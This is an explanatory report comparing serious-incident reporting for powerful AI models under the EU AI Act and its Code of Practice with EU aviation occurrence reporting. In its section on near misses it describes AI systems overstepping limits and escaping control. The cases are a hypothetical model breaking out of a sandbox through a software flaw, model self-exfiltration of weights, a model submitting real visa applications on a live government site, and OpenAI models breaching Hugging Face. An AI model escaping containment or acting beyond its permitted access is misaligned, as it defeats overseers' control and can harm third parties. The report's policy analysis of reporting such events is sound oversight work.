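# Serious incident reporting under the EU general-purpose AI Code compared with EU aviation occurrence reporting

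## The two reporting regimes and their legal basis

Incident reporting systems collect accounts of accidents, malfunctions and close calls so that the people who run or supervise a technology can learn from them before something worse happens. The European Union has required such reporting in civil aviation for more than twenty years. The current rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since 15 November 2015. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and ground staff report dangerous events to their employers, who pass the reports on to a national authority or to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The reports then go into one database, the European Central Repository.

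Since 2 August 2025, the EU has had a counterpart to aviation occurrence reporting for general-purpose AI models. These models can write text and code on almost any subject, and other companies build products on them. Companies that place the most capable of these models on the EU market must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

Both laws address the same problem. An authority needs to hear about a danger from the people who first learn of it, but those people usually work for the company with the most to lose from disclosure.

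### The duty on AI providers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose models and their providers. It places a few extra duties only on providers of models with systemic risk, which are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

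Under Article 55(1)(c), a provider must keep track of relevant information about serious AI incidents, document it, and report it "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, and must cover possible corrective measures. The provision sets no deadline in days and has no list of contents for the report.

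The detail on AI incident reporting comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code) is for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with several rounds of comment from companies and civil society. Commitment 9 of the Code (Measures 9.1 to 9.4) sets out how a company should find, document and report serious AI incidents. Signatories also promise to use what they learn from incidents in their continuous assessment of a model's risks.

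Article 55(1)(c) of the Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it signs the Code. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A provider that does not sign must show compliance in another way.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and clarified the legal effect of signing the Code. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they give no presumption of conformity. In EU product law, a manufacturer that follows an official harmonised standard has that presumption, so authorities must treat its product as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Signatories may rely on the Code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but this gives them weaker protection than the presumption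 would. The same recital explains why lawmakers withdrew the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has therefore broken a commitment, but to find a breach of the law, the Commission would presumably still have to show that the delay was "undue" under Article 55.

Most of the large Western developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers were not among the signatories.

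The chairs wrote in their statement on the Code that they had drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk duties. Their examples in July 2025 were the providers of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also warned that the computing threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, would cover hundreds within a few years by the estimates they cited. They urged the Commission to raise it or to find criteria closer to actual capability. Rules written for so few companies, which all know one another, can look quite different from rules for hundreds.

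Companies that have not signed the Code may still end up following parts of it. On 4 November 2025 the Commission issued a form for reports under Article 55(1)(c), meant for providers under the article whether or not they have signed the Code. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), the form's fields match the information that the Code's Commitment 9 asks for.

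Providers had to comply with the duty from 2 August 2025, though those with models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect.

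The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so no national regulator shares this work. Its AI Office receives the incident reports, judges whether a provider has complied and prepares any sanction. In July 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Safety unit alone. The AI Omnibus amended the Act to entitle the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

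### Article 73, a separate duty

Article 55(1)(c) and Article 73 of the AI Act are easy to confuse because both concern "serious incidents" and use the same definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products with sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or helping doctors read scans. These providers report to the market surveillance authority, a national product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident happened, within time limits set by the Act itself.

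The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the draft explicitly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The draft's examples, such as a recruitment tool that rejects qualified candidates because of their ethnicity, are therefore not official guidance on what a provider must report under Article 55(1)(c).

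The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, later postponed the core rules on high-risk systems (Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III). These now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, except for provisions with their own dates.

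On the most likely reading, Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but has almost nothing to apply to, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not start until December 2027. National authorities were also hardly ready. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single contact point, although they were due to do so by August 2025.

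The Omnibus also made the two duties less distinct. Under a new Article 75(1a), some Article 73 reports will go to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies when the same company or corporate group built both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, with exceptions for fields such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The AI Office then passes the information to the national regulator. A developer that sells a hiring tool running on its own frontier model could one day have to send the AI Office two reports on the same serious incident, under different articles and timetables.

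For AI inside aircraft, the AI Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but leaves aviation authorities in charge. A faulty AI component that endangers a flight therefore falls under the aviation system.

### Regulation 376/2014

Directive 2003/42/EC set Europe's first common rules on reporting aviation occurrences. A directive binds member states to a result but leaves each to write its own national law. Regulation 376/2014 replaced the 2003 directive and two 2007 Commission regulations on pooling and sharing the data, and this single text became law in every member state at once. Member states have very little room to depart from it. Commission staff explain in EASA's official guidance, *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, that a country may go further than the Regulation only where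 the Regulation itself allows it. For example, a government may not set a shorter reporting deadline, even if that might seem good for safety.

Lawmakers explained in the aviation regulation's recitals that the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade while traffic was expected to grow, so the number of accidents could rise. Smaller incidents and deficiencies often reveal a hazard before an accident happens, and studying only accidents would miss these signals.

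Under Article 1(2) of the aviation regulation, occurrence reports serve only to prevent accidents and incidents, and nobody may use them to assign blame or liability. A recital adds that authorities should not use the exchanged information to set benchmarks for safety performance either. The Code does not define the purpose of its incident reports as clearly. It asks readers to interpret its commitments in light of the aim "to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and one of its recitals states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, without specifying what the AI Office should use the reports for.

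Aviation occurrence reporting runs through four levels, starting with organisations (airlines, manufacturers, maintenance firms, airports and air traffic services). Each organisation must run its own reporting systems, appoint someone to handle the reports independently, analyse them, and fix any problems it finds. Small organisations may share these tasks or, with the authority's agreement, use a simplified procedure.

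Most organisations pass reports on to the competent authority of their member state. A government can give this role to its civil aviation authority, its accident investigators or another independent body. The competent authority keeps a national database, checks what organisations do about the risks they find, and can require further action if their response looks inadequate. EASA has the same role for organisations that it certifies or approves itself. The Commission is legally responsible for the European Central Repository and analyses its contents with EASA and the national authorities through a network of aviation safety analysts.

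The EU has amended the Regulation once since 2014. The *Final Provisions* of Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation, replaced only Article 3(2), which defines the scope. The new version applies the reporting rules to aircraft covered by the 2018 law. It excludes drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, unless the event caused a fatal or serious injury or also involved a crewed aircraft. The rest of the EU's consolidated text, dated 11 September 2018, is unchanged since 2014.

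### Reporting and accident investigation

Aviation has a second procedure for its most serious events, under Regulation 996/2010. Article 5, as amended in 2018, requires a safety investigation of every accident and every aviation serious incident involving the aircraft it covers. If two airliners come within metres of each other on a runway, for example, the crews and controllers file occurrence reports, as they would for lesser events. Separately, the national safety investigation authority receives notice and opens an investigation.

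Regulation 376/2014 is not meant to interfere with those investigations, but the two procedures share information. Investigators have full access to their national database of occurrences, which helps them decide what else to investigate, and their final reports go into the European Central Repository.

The AI Act has no equivalent of aviation's safety investigation authority. After a serious incident, the AI provider investigates its own model, and the AI Office, which also enforces the rules, provides the outside check. Roles overlap in aviation too, since the civil aviation authority that licenses an airline often also receives its occurrence reports. However, a separate safety investigation authority investigates crashes.

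| | AI: models with systemic risk | Aviation: occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, binding since 2 August 2025 and enforceable since 2 August 2026; Commitment 9 of the voluntary Code for the detail | Regulation 376/2014, binding since 15 November 2015; scope amended in 2018 |
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, about 5 to 15 companies on the drafters' assumption | Aviation organisations of every size, and individual staff such as pilots, controllers and mechanics |
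| Who receives reports | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The employer first, as a rule; then the competent authority or EASA; then the European Central Repository |
| Stated purpose | None in Article 55(1)(c); under the Code, to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Solely to prevent accidents and incidents, without attributing blame or liability |

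## What must be reported: harm that has happened or danger that was present

AI companies have to report when one of their models has contributed to serious harm, whereas pilots, controllers and mechanics have to report when something has put an aircraft or a person in danger, even if no one is hurt. The trigger determines how early an authority can learn of a problem. However, the Code's rules on cybersecurity breaches also seem to require some reports before anyone has been harmed.

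### The harms listed in the AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes a listed harm, "directly or indirectly". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, gives the list under four letters:

- (a) a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- (b) critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
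- (c) someone infringes obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official interpretation of these terms. It is meant for high-risk systems, but providers of general-purpose models will probably consult it.

Under limb (a), the draft counts any condition that puts a person in hospital or keeps them there longer, and even a temporary impairment of a bodily function. It also counts psychological disease serious enough to keep someone from significant life activities.

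Limb (b) uses a 2022 directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any asset, facility, network or system that is necessary for an essential service. The limb is demanding because it requires "irreversible" disruption. The Commission's examples include a destroyed power substation that takes years to replace and civil registries that nobody can reliably reconstruct. By that standard, an AI-assisted attack that blacked out a city for two days would fall outside limb (b) if engineers then restored everything. It would still count under limb (a) if a patient died during the blackout.

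Limb (c) is the only one that neither uses the word "serious" nor names a harm as grave as death. Taken literally, it could cover a single unlawful use of one person's data. The European Commission reads it narrowly, and would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly and on a large scale with rights under the EU Charter. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region.

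The draft's test for property damage under limb (d) is whether the damage stops the owner from using the property for its intended purpose. The repair cost is not decisive, but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Serious environmental harm could include contamination or the disruption of an ecosystem.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" covers harm that occurs through a human decision. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading, the resulting injury counts. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the incident. The Commission excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use of the system, unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. That exclusion would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. Signatories of the Code must also assess in advance how people might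 misuse a model for cyberattacks or weapons, so they could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable.

### The Code's four groups of events

Measure 9.3 of the Code sorts reportable events into four groups, each with its own deadline of between two and 15 days. In the version that the European Commission published, they are:

1. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
2. a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights;
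3. the death of a person;
4. serious harm to mental or physical health, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Exfiltration means accessing the weights or moving them out of secure storage without authorization. The Code's term "(self-)exfiltration" also covers a model that does this itself.

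A signatory must report if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to one of these events, or if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood", so it cannot wait for proof. The suspicion concerns only the link between the model and the event. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice on a dose, the provider should report the death even if it does not know whether the advice was to blame. If the patient had noticed that the dose was wrong and thrown the pills away, the provider would have nothing to report under this test, even if the advice was certainly dangerous.

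The discarded pills would be what the Code calls a near miss, where a serious incident "could have" happened but did not. Signatories have to consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. A near miss can also require them to reassess their safety framework or update the Model Report, in which they justify to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. A report on a serious AI incident should also include any related patterns the company has detected, which may include data on near misses.

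The Code does not require a separate report on a near miss, so the AI Office can learn of one from a revised Model Report or from a report about some later harm. A signatory must revise the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, and it makes that judgement itself. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

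### Systems, models and stolen weights

The definition in Article 3(49) refers to an AI *system*, while Article 55(1)(c) places the reporting duty on the provider of a *model*. An AI system takes inputs and produces content, predictions or decisions, and the model is one part of it. If a hospital's software gives an answer that leads to a patient's death, the company that trained the underlying model could argue that the failing system belonged to someone else.

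Under that argument, Article 55(1)(c) would rarely apply, since a model normally harms people through some system. It makes more sense to read the two provisions together, so that when an AI system is involved in a serious incident, a model's provider reports it if the model contributed. The Code supports this reading because it refers to the "involvement" of the model. One of its recitals states that the chapter concerns only models, but that signatories should also consider the software into which others may integrate them.

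A model under test can also be part of an AI system. If a developer connects the model to tools and lets it work on its own in a laboratory, the combination appears to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires some autonomy and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Model weights stored on a server do not obviously meet that definition.

The weights raise a further problem because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definition of any term defined in Article 3 of the Act, including "serious incident". It is therefore unclear whether a company must report that an intruder has copied its weights if the intruder is not known to have done anything with them.

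A company could reasonably argue that it need not report the theft of a model's weights. Measure 9.3 belongs to a commitment on serious incidents, which the Act limits to events that lead to a listed harm. Copying a file does not itself injure anyone, and it would not be serious harm to property under the test in the Commission's draft, since the owner can still use the original. On this view, the cybersecurity group only sets a deadline for breaches that also cause a listed harm, such as an attack that wipes out a hospital's patient records. The causal test also fits theft poorly, because the model's involvement does not lead to the breach when a human intruder takes the weights.

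The argument for reporting a theft of model weights, even if no harm has followed, starts from the text of Measure 9.3, which ties the initial report to a list of events that includes exfiltration of weights. That entry would be nearly useless if it applied only after the theft had led to death or destruction. Signatories should also read the Code in light of its aim of mitigating systemic risks. Reporting a theft fits that aim because a thief with the weights can run the model without its developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards.

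The case for reporting seems stronger for companies that have signed the Code, but the Code cannot add a fifth harm to the Act's list. A company that has not signed appears to have no legal duty to report a theft of model weights that has led to none of the listed harms, and the Commission would have difficulty fining a signatory under Article 55(1)(c) for not reporting one. The AI Office could at least explain how it interprets Measure 9.3, since the Code requires signatories to read it in line with the Office's guidance.

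### What aviation counts as an occurrence

Regulation 376/2014 defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so if nobody dealt with it. This includes both crashes and a loose panel that a mechanic finds in the hangar. The previous directive (European Union, 2003) had a narrower definition that left out accidents and aviation serious incidents, which other rules covered.

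Under EASA's official guidance, the definition still excludes events with no bearing on safety, such as a crew member's complaint about a commercial matter. It also excludes data that computers collect automatically, for example from an airline's routine monitoring of flight recorders, although other rules may cover such data. But if a military flight reveals an unsafe condition in an aircraft type that also has civil approval, the event is reportable.

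Under Article 4(1), staff must report occurrences that "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety" and that belong to one of four categories:

- the operation of the aircraft, including collisions, fuel problems and crew incapacitation;
- its technical condition, maintenance and repair;
- air navigation services, such as air traffic control;
- airports and ground services, including baggage handling.

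"Significant risk" would be a difficult standard for a tired pilot to apply after a night flight. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) therefore lists the reportable events, in separate annexes for the four categories, so that each person can find the events relevant to their job. A simplified list applies to light and less complex aircraft. These are some of the entries in the original text, which the Commission has since amended:

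- "Any rejected take-off", meaning that the crew starts the take-off run and then stops.
- A "level bust", in which an aircraft strays from the altitude that air traffic control has assigned to it.
- A resolution advisory from the airborne collision avoidance system, an automatic instruction to climb or descend because another aircraft is too close.
- Crew fatigue that affects, or could affect, the crew's ability to do their work safely.
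- A separation minima infringement, in which aircraft come closer together than the prescribed distance.

Many entries require almost no judgement from the reporter. A crew that rejects a take-off must report it, even if the reason was trivial and the passengers noticed only a delay. Other entries do require judgement. For instance, a crew must report a misunderstood radio message only if the mistake endangered someone or could have done so. The Commission often named an observable event where it could, and used the vaguer test of danger for events that are usually harmless.

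The lists also cover maintenance and manufacturing, so a fault can be reportable before the aircraft has carried any passengers. Mechanics must report a significant malfunction of safety-critical equipment during maintenance testing, and incorrectly assembled parts that they find during an unrelated inspection. Manufacturers must report products that leave the factory with deviations from the design that could make them unsafe.

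### Why aviation does not wait for accidents

Recital 5 of Regulation 376/2014 states that experience has shown that lesser events often come before accidents. It adds that purely reactive systems, which learn only from accidents, have been of limited use in continuing to improve safety. EASA's guidance describes the Regulation as part of a move to a "proactive" system that continuously looks for new hazards.

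The case for reporting danger as well as harm is usually called the precursor argument. A crash tends to happen only when several things go wrong at once. Two airliners might collide because a pilot misheard an altitude, the controller missed the mistake and the collision avoidance system failed. Most misheard altitudes cause no harm, because the controller or the collision avoidance system catches the mistake. If airlines report these cases too, an authority may notice that two similar call signs keep confusing pilots and have one of them changed. Call sign confusion is on the Commission's list. An authority that waited for collisions would have far fewer cases to study, and people would have died in each one.

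The argument depends on harmless events and disasters sharing causes. Aviation's long record of accident investigations supports that assumption, and its lists reflect what investigators found. Even so, a precursor is much easier to recognise after an accident. According to Recital 41 of the Regulation, analysts who then return to old reports find risks they might otherwise have missed.

The link is less well established for AI. A model that breaks out of a test environment without doing damage may well have the same faults as one that breaks out and attacks a company. But a model that slowly worsens a user's mental illness, or unfairly rejects job applicants, may never produce a distinct close call to report. The precursor argument therefore seems strongest for loss of control, cyberattacks and security failures, and weaker for harms that build up across thousands of ordinary conversations.

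### The same term for opposite events

"Serious incident" means nearly opposite things in aviation and AI law. In aviation, *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), the European Union's law on accident investigation, defines a serious incident by "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". If someone dies or is seriously injured in the operation of the aircraft, the event is an accident instead. In AI law, an incident is serious when it leads to death or another listed harm.

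Comparing serious incident figures from the two systems could easily mislead readers, because every AI serious incident involves actual harm, while a hundred aviation serious incidents in a year might involve no deaths. The nearest AI equivalent of an aviation serious incident is the Code's near miss.

| What happened | AI rules for models with systemic risk | Aviation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or suffered serious injury | AI serious incident; the provider must report it if its model contributed | Accident; mandatory report and a safety investigation |
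| An accident or other serious harm very nearly happened | Near miss; no separate report, unless the event is also a serious cybersecurity breach | Aviation serious incident; mandatory report and a safety investigation |
| A fault or mistake could have led to danger if nobody had corrected it | At most a near miss; no separate report | Occurrence; mandatory report if it is on the Commission's list |

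### A near collision and an escaped model

Suppose an airliner climbs past its assigned altitude and approaches another aircraft. The collision avoidance system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and both aircraft land on time.

Several entries on the Commission's list apply. The first crew has had a level bust, and both crews have received a resolution advisory. If the aircraft came closer than the prescribed distance, the controller has to report a separation minima infringement. None of these entries requires injury or damage, so the events must be reported despite the safe landing.

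The event may also be an aviation serious incident, in which case a safety investigation follows as well. The first example annexed to European Union Regulation 996/2010 is a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre. The Swiss investigation board, STSB, lists the unintentional convergence of two aircraft as a typical example.

Suppose an AI company is testing a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. The model finds a flaw in the sandbox software, gets online and reads a few public web pages. Engineers notice within an hour and shut the model down. It has not damaged anything, entered anyone else's systems or copied its own weights.

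The escape is probably a malfunction under Article 3(49), since the European Commission's draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction. But it is not an AI serious incident, because it led to none of the listed harms. The groups in Measure 9.3 for deaths, infrastructure and other harms do not apply for the same reason.

The cybersecurity group is more debatable. The Code does not define a "serious cybersecurity breach", and under its glossary the word "including" introduces a non-exhaustive list of examples. A cautious signatory might therefore decide that a model's escape from its developer's sandbox was such a breach. Another might argue that nobody's data or systems were harmed, and that the Act's definition prevails in any case. Unless the AI Office takes the broader view, the escape is a near miss, which the company should consider in its risk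 assessment but need not report.

Small changes to the story would change the result. If the model had copied its weights to an outside server, the event would be self-exfiltration, which the Code explicitly names. If it had broken into another company's network, that would be a cyberattack and could also involve a listed harm.

Real cases can also stop short of harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that could not load a practice form during testing and instead submitted incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. Officials processed none of them.

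The duties in Article 55 may also not apply if the company has not yet released the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, they begin only when a company places a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release.

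MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts about a related exemption for research and testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act does not specify what happens when a model escapes from a contained test into the real world. The Code's commitment covers a model's "entire lifecycle", including development before release, but the Act's definitions take precedence. A company might still have to report if the escaped model was an internal version of one already on sale, because the Code can treat several versions as the same model.

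In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was reportable under the Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

### How much should depend on harm

The Hugging Face breach prompted two legal researchers to propose a broader duty to report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the duty should depend on how much an event would change what the government or the public knows about the risks. They would include events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. A sandbox escape could qualify on each of these grounds, whether or not it did any damage.

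The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach probably did not meet all of these conditions, and California officials concluded that it fell below their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

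Arnold and Llerena have two main objections to such thresholds. First, the authorities will hear about an event that kills many people or causes enormous damage anyway, so a mandatory report adds little. Second, nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows a greater risk, until someone has investigated. A law that makes reporting depend on these questions requires the company to answer them before it reports, when the report should help to answer them.

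The second objection applies only partly to the EU rules, because a signatory of the Code can report on reasonable suspicion and may leave gaps in its first report. The first objection is also weaker in the EU, because one death is enough to trigger a report, and the public might never connect a single death with a chatbot. But the EU rules can miss informative events such as a sandbox escape that causes no harm.

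There are also good reasons for a high threshold. Companies face fines under the AI Act, so they need to know what the law requires of them. A court can establish that someone died, but whether a serious incident "could have" happened is a matter of opinion. Whether an event would change a regulator's view depends on what the regulator already knows, which the company cannot see.

The present definition is unclear in places, though. The Commission acknowledges in its draft that the Act does not define "incident" or "serious harm to the environment", and sets no threshold for a serious disruption of infrastructure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) prepared an overview of the definition's key terms for companies.

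Another concern is that a duty to report every near miss would add to companies' reporting work. They may already have to report the same event under several EU laws, including those on cybersecurity and medical devices. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* refers to provisions in the Act that are meant to limit overlapping duties and "reporting fatigue". A duty to report near misses might also discourage companies from testing their models hard, since a demanding test is more likely to produce something they would have to report.

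The European Commission also values the "filtering function" of a high reporting threshold, which keeps authorities from receiving information about events that need no action from them. Models with very large numbers of users produce strange or mistaken answers every day, and many of these could have hurt someone in slightly different circumstances. An AI Office with a few dozen evaluators could miss an important warning among thousands of trivial ones.

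Whether to require reports of harm or of danger depends partly on what the reports are for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that existing proposals differ, and even conflict, in their design and policy goals. A threshold of harm suits a system that mainly holds companies to account for damage, but it suits prevention much less well. The Commission's draft on high-risk systems has both aims, and begins with an "early warning system" for identifying dangerous patterns. A report of harm in one country can warn the others, but it comes too late to help the first victims.

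Arnold and Llerena try to address the objections about cost by requiring only a brief notice or an entry in a periodic summary for a wide range of events. Lawmakers would reserve more demanding reports for a narrower group. Companies could combine and anonymise some reports so that they did not suffer for having looked for problems. Regulators could revise the list of reportable events as they learned more, since an event that is surprising today may be well understood in two years.

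Aviation offers a partial precedent. The Commission decides in advance which events are informative enough to report and lists them, so pilots do not have to make that judgement. It can amend the list without reopening the Regulation. Operators of simpler aircraft have a shorter list, which reduces their burden but still covers events in which nobody was hurt. A comparable AI entry might be "any connection to the internet from a test environment that was meant to be isolated". An engineer could apply that rule without deciding whether the model had deceived anyone or how close it had come to causing harm.

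Such a list would answer much of the objection about legal certainty. The number of reports would depend on what the list includes. Unauthorised connections from a sandbox should be rare enough for the AI Office to read about each one, but dangerous answers from a popular chatbot might not be. Only 5 to 15 companies are expected to fall under the duty, so a short list of observable security and control failures looks manageable. Requiring reports of every near miss in ordinary use would be much harder to justify.

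## Who reports: individuals and companies, mandatory and voluntary streams

In aviation, the duty to report falls first on individuals, such as the pilot who rejected a take-off, and then on the organisation they work for. Everyone else can report voluntarily. The AI rules require only the company to report and have no voluntary stream comparable to aviation's.

### The people who must report in aviation

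Article 4(6) of Regulation 376/2014 names seven groups of people who must report in person:

- the pilot in command or, if the pilot cannot report, the next crew member in the chain of command;
- people who design, manufacture, maintain or modify aircraft or their parts, or who monitor whether aircraft remain airworthy;
- people who sign an airworthiness review certificate or release an aircraft or part to service;
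- air traffic controllers and flight information service officers;
- people whose work is connected with safety management at an airport;
- people who install, maintain, repair or inspect air navigation facilities;
- ground handlers, including those who fuel, load, de-ice and tow aircraft.

Many of these people work where a manager may not notice when something goes wrong. A ground handler who dents a fuselage with a baggage loader may be the only witness. If only the airline had a duty to report, it would depend on the handler choosing to speak up.

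The list leaves out passengers, and it covers cabin crew and co-pilots only when the captain cannot report. Under the Commission guidance in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), people must report a listed event only if it falls within their own area of work and they were directly involved. A pilot who hears about another crew's problem over the radio may report it but does not have to.

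Some listed events are reportable only if someone was in danger. According to the guidance, pilots who conclude that nobody was in danger can leave such an event unreported without breaking the rule. But the Commission expects them to report if they suspect, without being certain, that an event is reportable.

Several people may have to report the same event. In EASA's example, two aircraft collide on the ground, and two pilots from different airlines, a controller, an airport safety manager and a ground handler are involved or witness it. All five must report. But if two ground handlers from the same company find a dangerous object on the tarmac together, one report is enough.

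Duplicate reports take time, but each may contain something the others lack. After a misunderstood instruction, the controller knows what the tower intended and the pilot knows what the crew heard. Overlapping duties also make it harder to hide a mistake, because the controller may report an event that the pilot does not. Recital 38 of the EU regulation provides for penalties if someone intentionally fails to make a required report and another person's report mentions them.

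### From the person to the authority

Individuals normally report to the organisation that employs them or uses their services. The organisation must then pass on all mandatory reports, usually to the authority that certified or approved it. Ground handling companies, which often have no such certificate, report to the member state where they are established. An airline with operating certificates from two countries reports to each country about the aircraft that fly under that country's certificate.

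An organisation is not at fault for failing to pass on an event that nobody reported to it. The personal duty to report partly closes this gap, because an individual who fails to report can still be at fault.

Reports can also go directly to the authorities. Under Article 4(6), people are to use their organisation's system or, "failing that", the system of a member state or of EASA. The member state can be the one where the organisation is established or, for pilots, the one that issued, validated or converted their licence. On a narrow reading, "failing that" covers only people with no organisation to report to, such as a private pilot who owns an aircraft.

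In its guidance, the Commission reads the phrase more broadly and says people may also report directly to the authority if they are not confident in their organisation's system. A mechanic who suspects that an airline would suppress a report about a skipped inspection could therefore bypass the airline. The Commission still treats the employer's system as the normal channel, and asks people to report each event through only one route.

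The direct route probably matters even if few people use it, because an organisation that knows its staff can report elsewhere has a reason to run a reporting system they trust.

### Aviation's voluntary stream

Article 5 also requires every organisation, every member state and EASA to set up a voluntary reporting system. These systems collect occurrences that the mandatory stream may miss and other safety-related information that the reporter perceives as an actual or potential hazard. For example, a controller who thinks pilots could easily confuse two taxiway signs can report this before anyone takes a wrong turn.

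The voluntary stream is open to people outside the seven groups, and to people within them who want to report something not on the Commission's list. Reporting the same event can therefore be mandatory for one person and voluntary for another. For example, if an aircraft runs off the runway, the captain must report it, while another crew member may do so voluntarily.

Organisations must analyse the voluntary reports they receive, but under Articles 5(5) and 5(6) they need to forward only those that "may involve an actual or potential aviation safety risk". This test is vague, and an airline could use it to hold back embarrassing reports. The Commission therefore expects organisations to discuss with their authority which types of event qualify, so that all organisations under one authority apply the test the same way. A member state can also remove the discretion by requiring organisations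 to forward every voluntary report.

EASA's *4.1 What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* states that the mandatory and voluntary streams exist to clarify the duties of individuals and organisations, and that authorities should handle reports from both in the same way. A cabin attendant's voluntary report can therefore end up in the European Central Repository alongside a captain's mandatory one. Organisations may also move a report to the other stream if the reporter chose the wrong one, and Article 5(8) allows a single system for both.

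Some people may not want to report to either their employer or a regulator. Article 5(7) allows member states, EASA and organisations to create further systems, which can send reports to other bodies and can involve the aviation industry or professional organisations of aviation staff. For instance, a pilots' association could help run a scheme for its members. The recitals encourage these new systems and allow organisations to keep existing ones that work well.

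### How an AI company learns of incidents

Neither Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act nor Commitment 9 of the Code gives an engineer or safety researcher a personal duty to report an incident to the AI Office. The company decides whether an event qualifies as an AI serious incident and writes the report.

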